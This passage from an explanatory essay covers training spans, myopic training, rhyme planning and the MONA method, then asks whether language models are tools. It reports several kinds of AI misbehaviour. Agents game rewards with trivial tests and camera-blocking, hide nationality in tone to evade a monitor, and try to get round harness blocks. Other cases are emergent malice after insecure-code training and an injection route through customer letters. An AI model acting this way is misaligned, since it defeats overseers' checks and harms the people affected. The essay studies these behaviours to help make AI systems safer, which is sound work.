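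Later losses can't affect the choice of earlier tokens, however, because the text is fixed. Whatever the model predicts at position 1, the real second token comes next. Pretraining can adjust an early computation to help with later predictions, but it can't favour an early token for making the rest of the text easier to predict.

### Preparing for later tokens

Researchers can often read information about later tokens from a network's vectors at an earlier position. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will help later, even though it is useless for the present prediction. In *breadcrumbs*, what the network computes for the present prediction happens to help later too.

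To tell them apart, they trained networks without the second group of gradient terms. They call this *myopic training*. A network trained this way can still use its earlier computations, but training did not adjust them to reduce later losses.

They first tried it on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a signal that is either 0 or 1. The right output is x if the signal is 0, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is 1. A small two-layer network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when needed. The sum excludes the current number, so computing its sine helps only with later outputs.

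Normally trained networks learned to do this. Their loss, scaled for how often the signal was 1, ranged from 0.003 to 0.096. The myopic networks' loss ranged from 0.97 to 1.26, and always answering zero would give 1.26. The normal networks computed sines in advance even when the signal was 1 only 1% of the time, so that any given sine had a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed.

On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means the myopic model's typical probability for the right token was about 11% lower. A version that could not use earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model got most of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare for later tokens. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap grew with model size,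 but those models had already been trained normally before the experiments began.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. This is surprising if preparation matters more in larger models. The difference may come partly from where each team cut the gradient. Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust the weights that turn earlier vectors into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked those adjustments too, which makes it harder for the network to learn what attention should pass on.

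Even so, the story models learned simple grammar about equally well both ways. The paper also describes a third reason for apparently useless information. Every position uses the same weights, so something the network learns because it helps at one position can also appear at positions where it doesn't help. In Gemma 2, a pretrained two-billion-weight model, features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to forecasts of the next few tokens than features that mainly affected the immediate prediction. This favours breadcrumbs as the explanation for much of the look-ahead.

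### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyme is a clearer test, because a poet who waits until the last word to look for a rhyme may find that none fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers had trained a second network to break the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To find out whether these features mattered, the researchers changed them:

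1. They suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, and the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead.
2. They suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", which made "green" a likely ending. The same change at other positions had no effect.
3. They added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases.

After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", so the planned word had influenced the words leading up to it. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

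Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through later stages of training, so this experiment can't show which stage produced the planning. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including base versions that had not been tuned to follow instructions. They averaged the internal vectors for lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single position near the end of the first line. In one case this changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They found signs of planning in base models too, though usually weaker, so next-token training can produce it. Human poets write towards their rhymes, so guessing the rhyme helps a model predict the words before it.

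Other tests found more limited evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require a plan both to cause the later word and to shape the text before it so that the word fits. In the Qwen-3 family, only models with at least 14 billion weights reliably wrote "an" before "accountant" when asked who handles financial records. Features for the planned noun helped cause the choice of "an". When the researchers changed the rhyme features in couplets, larger models often switched to the new rhyme, but the words leading up to it did not make it any more likely.

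The two studies measured this differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word, then checked whether the model still completed the second line with the right rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. That push may have hidden some of the help the model got from the wording of the second line.

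*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a vector inside a language model can predict a coming rhyme without having much effect on it. In the largest models of three families, Ma and Rui could predict the rhyme from the vector at the line break. They then replaced that vector with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models kept using the last word of the first line. The experiment used only five pairs of poems, but Maar and colleagues also found the line break important in only a few models.

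How far ahead a network prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models prepare mainly over a short range for strings generated by a grammar, and over a longer range for path-finding. In written-out reasoning, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found early hints of the answer but little sign of a precise plan several steps ahead. Newer models still prepare rhymes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* used a method that turns internal activity into readable text to show Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end the carrot couplet with "rabbit".

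### One reward for many tokens

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own text, receives a reward and becomes more likely to write text that scores well. Unlike in pretraining, the tokens it writes affect what comes later. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, that this may put more pressure on models to plan. A model that fails to predict "an" in pretraining still receives the real "an" before it has to predict "accountant", whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake.

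One can treat the whole reply as a single action or each token as a separate action. Suppose a model answers a question with "Rain", "tomorrow" and a stop token, and the finished reply earns a reward R = 1. If the reply is one action, a basic method changes the weights in proportion to

R · ∇ log p(y | x)

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Since the probability of a reply is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

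log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

The reward therefore multiplies the term for every token. If each token is a separate action, the first two earn nothing immediately and the third earns 1. The method then credits each action with all the reward that follows it, which gives the same result:

| | "Rain" | "tomorrow" | Stop token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received at once | 0 | 0 | 1 |
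| Credit if the reply is one action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit if each token is an action and later rewards count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit if each token is an action and only its immediate reward counts | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The training span depends on how far back training assigns credit for the reward, not on what one calls an action. In the last row, training would reinforce only the decision to stop.

Sharing the reward this way is crude. Suppose "Sun tomorrow" gets a reward of 0 and the software subtracts the average reward, 0.5, from each reward. Each token in "Rain tomorrow" then gets a credit of +0.5 and each token in "Sun tomorrow" gets −0.5, although nothing was wrong with "tomorrow". Methods that score tokens separately, or estimate halfway through a reply how well it is going, can assign credit more precisely. The two descriptions can then give different updates.

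### Rewards for conversations and episodes

The same calculation works for a conversation or an agent episode. The environment's factors in the probability of the exchange don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. Training therefore applies the final reward to every token the model wrote, but not to the tokens it received.

In the Lisbon exchange, one rating at the end would credit all 160 of the model's tokens, including the 80 that ended in the tool call. Separate ratings for the two answers could instead credit 130 and 30 tokens, respectively. Someone who saw only the transcript could not tell which method a developer had used.

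Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained language models over episodes of two steps, using ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison with their own method. If rᵢ is the reward at step i, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at that step to maximise the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the episode. The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

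Training over a long span lets a model learn useful preparatory steps, such as writing a test before fixing a program. It can also encourage *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by doing something its developers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action that looks harmless sets up a later one that is rewarded.

### Myopia

*Myopia* is the proposal that a system should optimise only within a short span. If a later reward can't affect the training of the present step, training gives the system no incentive to set up that reward. Wu and colleagues' myopic training instead limits which losses can shape a computation in pretraining, not which rewards can shape an action. They suggest that their version might also help with safety, because each forward pass would be easier to understand if everything in it served the next token.

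An early proposal for actions was the AI researcher Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents (2014), which act according to what an overseer would approve of, not what leads to the best measured outcome. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned the value of myopia in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). According to Farquhar and colleagues, Ngo was concerned that a network can learn to optimise for something while it runs, even if the training procedure only takes one step ahead into account.

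Another objection is that looking one step ahead can make an agent useless. A programmer who got credit only for the immediate result of each action would never stop to write a test. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, addresses this by adding a judge's forecast to the reward. At each step, the agent maximises

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to write tests if the overseer expects them to help. It gets no credit for a strategy whose benefit appears only in later rewards.

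### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better, unseen tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

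The second environment used invented loan applications. The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in the data. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with concern. The MONA agent didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

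The monitor's penalty did not cause the agent to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. The episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the first box going in, but an agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Without discounting future rewards, pushing in the second box raised the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

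All three environments were built to make this kind of cheating possible, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary training. The first two also had only two steps per episode. But all three show that changing the span alone, with the same rewards, can change what an agent learns.

The method works only if the overseer's forecast doesn't use the actual outcome. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each episode and used the result as the approval score. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, even though training optimised one step at a time. If a one-step reward is calculated from later events, the training span includes those events.

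MONA also needs a definition of a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could act on. In the Lisbon exchange, the tool call would therefore end one step and the first answer another. They advise developers to keep steps small enough to evaluate accurately, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers. It could also increase its reward by misleading the overseer about how well an action is likely to turn out.

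Short spans may also reduce performance, because an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. In January 2025, the researchers presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

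### What the span leaves open

A model rewarded over long episodes does not necessarily pursue long-range aims every time it is used. Suppose training rewards an agent for finished software repairs, and it learns to run the tests before it stops. It might run them because its computation represents the goal of a working program, or because it has learned a habit that suits repairs. It would receive the same reward in either case. If a user then asks it to translate a sentence, there may be no tests to run and nothing to plan beyond the reply.

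The loan experiment shows that behaviour can change while the span stays the same. Early in ordinary training, the agent found a way to cheat that needed little coordination between its two steps. Later it found a better one in which the steps worked together. Besides the span, what a model learns depends on what it tries during training, what its tasks make possible and how long training lasts.

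Training over a short span does not guarantee short-range behaviour either. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking but can't rule out the hacking itself, since a model may have acquired a tendency towards it elsewhere in training. They also point out that next-token training produces models that write coherent paragraphs.

A forward pass is a function of its input, whatever span the model was trained over. The span affects which function the network computes, so calling the network "just a function" doesn't show that training was unaffected by later consequences. A developer has to test a model in a particular use to find out how it behaves there. In the loan task, the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality and checked whether the decisions changed.

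## What each choice of unit implies for calling a model a tool

People usually call a model a tool to reassure someone. A calculator only displays a number, and a person decides what to do with it. The argument that AI could be safe in this way is older than today's chatbots, and the people who shaped it had different units in mind.

### The argument over tools and agents

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the charity had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given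 the data D. The tool then displays A, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries A out.

Karnofsky argued that nearly all software separates calculation from action and so can run as a tool. Such a tool would have no reason to trick its user, because it isn't instructed to maximize P. His unit is one question and one displayed answer, which for a language model is a generation that a person reads before anything else happens.

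Agents built on language models still separate choosing an action from carrying it out, because the model writes a command and the harness runs it. A developer who wants a tool can have the harness display the command instead of running it. But Karnofsky also expected a tool to reveal its calculation. Google Maps can show the other routes and their travel times, whereas a language model has no comparable list of options and scores, and its provider may hide the reasoning it wrote.

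Yudkowsky (2012) answered for the charity in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He pointed out that Google Maps can't check every route. A planning program has to take shortcuts, so its recommendation depends on how it searches as well as on P, and the user sees only the best plan it found. Explaining the plan can also be hard. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full explanation was a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval, since cars adjust their fuel mixture, operating systems reallocate memory and trading programs buy shares without it.

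His unit includes the person as well as the answer because he wanted to know what a human adds by being involved between a plan and its execution. He had thought about this at length but wrote that he could not yet state it precisely.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, treats a tool as a mathematical function from data to an output, which people then review and act on. Gwern expects such tools to lose out to agents, partly because people are slow. If human checks take up a share h of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most

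1 / h

If the checks take half the time, the speedup is limited to a factor of two. In the median coding session that Chang and colleagues measured, the model and its tools worked for only 20% of the time. Making them infinitely fast would have made the session 1.25 times as fast, while removing all the waiting would have made it five times as fast.

Gwern also expects agents to give better answers, because they can look things up, run experiments and choose which examples to learn from. An agent can always refrain from acting, so with enough experience to learn when to do so, it should do at least as well as a tool. This gives developers a reason to build agents, but it doesn't show that a system that only answers questions is unsafe. Gwern counts attention as a kind of action, since it selects which parts of the input to use. A forward pass also acts in that broad sense, but it is still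 a function that changes nothing outside itself.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". One example is translation, where the task ends once the system has turned the input text into output text. A translation system could draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology without having any aim beyond translating the text. Drexler's unit is a whole task, so it can be as large as an agent episode.

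Drexler sees less pressure to remove people than Gwern does. In missile guidance or financial trading, people may have to hand over control because decisions must be fast. For long-term strategy, they have time to choose among options an AI suggests, and an AI that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. But Drexler warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also sees no sharp boundary between agents and other systems.

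### From one pass to the loop

Calling a model only a function is correct for the forward pass, but that guarantees nothing about the loop that runs the passes.

Suppose a model writes a command that deletes a folder. One harness prints the command on a screen, and another runs it. Every forward pass up to that point is the same in both cases, with the same weights, tokens and probabilities, but only the second harness deletes the folder. Facts about the forward passes alone therefore can't guarantee that the folder is safe.

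People use the word "model" for all the units, so it is easy to prove a property at one unit and mistakenly claim it at another. For example, a company might say truthfully that its model stores nothing between requests, while the product built around the model saves notes about every user.

Some properties of a forward pass carry over to the larger units built from it. If no pass changes the weights, a million passes won't change them either. If each pass is deterministic and the software always picks the most probable token, the generation is deterministic too. Other properties don't carry over. A loop of passes may never end, even though each pass does. A pass also leaves behind nothing that the next one needs, but the loop adds each new token to the text that the next pass reads. One therefore has to check how the passes are connected before assuming that a property carries over.

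The same mistake can be made in the other direction. An agent that spends an afternoon repairing a calendar program may keep working towards that result through several failed tests, but it doesn't follow that any single forward pass had a working calendar as its aim.

### Answers that a person can check

If the unit is a generation, calling the model a tool amounts to Karnofsky's claim that the model answers a question and a person examines the answer before using it. That examination is a real safeguard if the answer arrives complete, the model calls no tools while writing it, and the person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

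How well people can check an answer depends on the question. Anyone can check that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying, however long it took to find the factors. Yudkowsky gives an example at the other extreme, a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer. Nobody can confirm that by reading the sequence, so the user has to run experiments or trust the answer.

A person can also check only what the answer contains. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who notes that a summary may leave out a serious drawback or present a plan in the most attractive light. The reader may then approve a plan they would have rejected if they had known more.

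People also check less carefully as they come to trust a system. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a day, 10 of them harmful, and a careful reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones, so one gets through. After a few months of mostly good answers, the reviewer starts to skim and catches only half, so five get through each day, although the model hasn't changed.

Gwern's history of *advanced chess*, in which a person and a computer play as a team, shows how far the human's role can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because people on the opposing team made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong move. By then, overruling the computer was more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

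### Influence through the user

In a chat session, the person who checks the answer also writes the next message, and the answer influences what they write and do. A chatbot without tools can therefore affect the world through its users. Drexler says the same of *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. Gwern's example is navigation apps. When thousands of drivers follow an app's directions, they change the traffic the app predicts and can make it worse.

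Yudkowsky uses an example from a reader's comment to show how a system that only displays text can do harm when someone believes its answer. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the patient, in despair, commits suicide. The disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing, so the answer is a complete success by a badly chosen measure.

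Drexler proposes a way to remove the incentive for such answers. Let q be the probability that a client follows a piece of advice, and v the value of the result if they do. If advice that nobody follows is worth nothing, its expected value is q × v. The numbers here are invented:

| Advice | q | v | q × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with its risks explained | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Plan B, with its risks explained | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 |
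| Plan A, with its risks left out | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |

A system built to maximise q × v would recommend plan A and hide its risks. A system built to maximise v alone would also recommend plan A, but it would gain nothing by hiding the risks, because v doesn't depend on how likely the client is to agree. It would also gain nothing by explaining them, so its developers would have to require accurate explanations separately.

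Market competition can bring the incentive back. Drexler points out that if developers compete for users, the most appealing advice may win even when it is harmful. Training can have the same effect if it rewards a model for how users react, especially if the reward covers whole conversations. Karnofsky's expectation that a tool would have no reason to trick anyone therefore depends on what its training rewarded, as well as on whether it displays its answers.

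### Limits on an episode

An agent episode may not produce a single answer for a person to approve. The claim that the model is a tool then has to depend on limits like Drexler's, which cover the agent's task, how long it may work and what it can access.

Inspecting the final result protects people only from harm in the result itself. Suppose an agent makes 60 tool calls to repair a program, and the twelfth call emails a customer. A programmer who reads the finished patch can reject it but can't unsend the email. Similarly, the police in Philadelphia had received the false tip long before anyone at Anthropic reviewed the run.

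A developer can require approval before every action, which divides the episode into pieces that a person can inspect before they happen. At half a minute per approval, approving 60 actions would take a person half an hour. It makes more sense to let the agent read files freely and require approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message or deleting data, because inspecting those afterward would be useless.

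Developers may also give up the approvals gradually. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described doing this with ordinary software. The administrator first writes a program that answers a question and, once the answers are reliable, lets it act on them with as little human input as possible, often while running permanently in the background. Even after learning from many errors how to do this safely, the administrator still got surprises. By the last version, it is no longer accurate to call the program a tool, even though its calculation may not have changed.

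### Why being a function settles nothing

A more basic objection to the phrase "only a function" is that being a function can't distinguish tools from agents, whichever unit we choose. Every agent, including the chess player in the earlier example, a guard dog and a coding agent, has a *policy*, a function from the history so far to its next action.

The objection applies even to a single forward pass. A network that turns a camera image into a steering angle is a function, and a car that runs it 20 times a second is driving itself. The network is part of an agent because it is connected to the camera and the wheels.

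Whether a system has a goal doesn't settle whether it is a tool either. Karnofsky conceded that one can fit a goal to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. A participant in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online discussion, worked out that this goal would be to make the pixels on the user's screen represent the shortest route. Nothing else in the world would count toward that goal unless it changed those pixels.

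That description suggests two more useful questions: how much of the world the goal covers, and what the system does when something gets in the way. If the screen breaks, Google Maps doesn't look for another way to reach the driver. A coding agent whose test fails tries a different repair, and if the harness blocks a command, it may look for a way around the block. To do this, it needs information about the obstacle. A forward pass can't receive that information after it starts, and neither can a generation without tools. Sessions and episodes can, so the difference between transformational and reactive systems matters for the claim that a model is a tool, even though both can be written as functions.

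### Whether these agents are continuous enough to be agents

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models are not agents in the normal sense. A normal agent remains recognisably the same during a run (*continuity*) and from one run to the next (*persistence*). They think language models undermine both because the models are stateless, choose words partly at random, can behave differently after small changes in wording, and deal with the world only through text. Adding a memory doesn't solve this, they argue, because it only gives more context to a model that itself never changes.

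Perrier and Bennett think the instability makes these systems less trustworthy, and they want developers to measure it before, during and after deployment. They don't conclude that the systems are tools, though their argument might seem to support that. An agent with no stable identity can still delete a folder, and it may be harder to predict whether it will.

Concluding that an agent is discontinuous because its model is stateless also infers a property of the whole from a property of one part. Harel's wristwatch has a state even though the rule for its buttons has none. Similarly, a half-repaired calendar program stays half-repaired in the agent's files even if the model retains nothing.

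Perrier and Bennett reply that such an agent's apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, shortens and orders its records, whereas a human being persists however anyone describes them. This difference is real, since an agent can lose a promise it made near the start of a long transcript when software compacts it. But this makes continuity a matter of degree that depends on the harness, and a good harness can preserve a lot.

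The other three weaknesses don't depend on the model being stateless, and a developer can measure their effects over whole episodes. Perrier and Bennett accept that how much these weaknesses matter is largely an empirical question. Even reusing a cache can change an episode, so a developer has to run the whole task many times before claiming that an agent always handles it the same way.

### The text-producing rule and its characters

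Another view places the agent in the text rather than in the model. *Janus' Simulators*, an article on the website Astral Codex Ten, describes three designs that early AI safety writers considered: an agent that pursues a built-in goal, a genie that carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle that answers questions. The writer Janus argued in 2022 that the GPT models were none of these. On this view, a language model is a *simulator*, a rule for continuing text, and the text may contain characters who have goals even if the rule has none.

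The model applies the rule in every forward pass, but a character develops over many tokens, so it exists only in a generation or a longer unit. Similarly, a novelist uses the same skill in every sentence, but a villain's plan may take several chapters to appear.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out a current version of this idea. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and this is the character that users talk to. Marks and colleagues explain several odd results this way:

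- Training a model to write insecure code made it express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips security holes into a program is more likely to be malicious, so the training changed what kind of character the Assistant was.
- When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model didn't become malicious in general. The code was essentially the same, but writing it was now a sign of following instructions.
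- Researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

The simulator view helps to say which unit a goal belongs to, but it doesn't make the goal harmless. Even if the model is a tool and only its characters are agents, a character can write a tool call that sends a real email. *Simulators vs Agents* (2025) points out that a model may behave safely because it imitates someone safe, and that it could also imitate someone deceptive.

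The rule may also have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe two possibilities. In one, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant with no purpose beyond producing plausible text. In the other, it is a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. They leave open which is more accurate and note that the answer may change as training changes. Gwern once considered dangerous planning inside a tool mostly theoretical, but reconsidered after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents when it had only learned to predict text.

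### Four properties of a tool

People who call something a tool usually expect it to start only when asked, stop by itself, produce output that someone can inspect before it has effects, and keep no memory of one job that could affect the next.

| Property | Forward pass | Generation | Chat session | Agent episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no memory | Yes, apart from rounding differences in a cache | Yes, if the service stores nothing that can change a later reply | Only if no notes or old transcripts carry over | Only if nobody keeps the files and notes it leaves |
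| Stops by itself | Yes | Usually, but only a limit guarantees it | No, the user ends it | Often, though a budget may have to stop it |
| Can be inspected before it has effects | Yes, but the output is a list of probabilities | Yes, unless the software streams it or runs tools during it | Each reply can, but not the whole session | Only if it is sealed off or a person approves each risky action |
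| Starts only when asked | Software starts it, usually without a separate request from a person | Yes in an ordinary chat, but a harness starts most of an agent's | Usually, because the user writes first | Not if a schedule or an event starts it |

The five questions for testing a unit did not cover the last property, because it concerns what happens before a run begins. This property also depends on what counts as asking. A person who sets up a nightly task asks once and gets 365 runs a year, and may have forgotten the task by the time a run goes wrong.

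### One model in three deployments

Suppose an insurance company uses one model, with the same weights, for three jobs.

The first is to sort incoming letters. The software gives the model one letter at a time and picks the most probable of three labels: "claim", "website fault" or "other". If each label is a single token, one forward pass per letter is enough. A letter that contains "Label this as a claim" might get the wrong label, but it can't make the system do anything except choose a label. An employee then reads the letter.

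The second is to answer customers' questions in a chat window. The model has no tools, the company saves no notes for later sessions, and every session starts with an empty transcript.

The third is to maintain the company's website. A coding agent starts at 2 a.m. every day and works for up to an hour on a copy of the code, in a container with no internet access. It then proposes a change, which a programmer accepts or rejects.

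| Deployment | Tool claim it supports | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Letter classifier | "It gives each letter one of three labels, and an employee reads the letter before anyone acts on it." | The label "claim" triggers a payment automatically |
| Chat assistant | "It writes only when a customer writes to it, keeps nothing for later sessions, and affects the outside world only through what people do with its replies." | The company gives it a tool for changing insurance policies, or lets it save notes |
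| Nightly coding agent | "It works for at most an hour a night on a copy of the code, and no change reaches the website until a programmer accepts it." | The agent gets permission to edit the live website |

None of the three claims is about the quality of the work. If the company receives 10,000 letters a week and the classifier has a 1% error rate, it mislabels 100 of them. A customer may cancel a policy because of bad advice from the chat assistant, even though the assistant changed nothing.

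The claim about the coding agent is the weakest. It doesn't include starting only when asked, because the schedule starts every run, or keeping no memory, because a flaw that the programmer misses on Monday is still in the code that the agent works on the next night. It also depends on the container having no route to the internet. In the four incidents at Anthropic, the people responsible believed their tests had no such route, and they were wrong.

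The company could also make its claims false by connecting two of the deployments. Suppose that, to save time, it has every letter labeled "website fault" start the coding agent, with the letter as the agent's task. The classifier still only chooses labels, and the agent still works on a copy. But anyone who can send the company a letter can now give the agent an assignment, and the agent may begin before any employee has read the letter.
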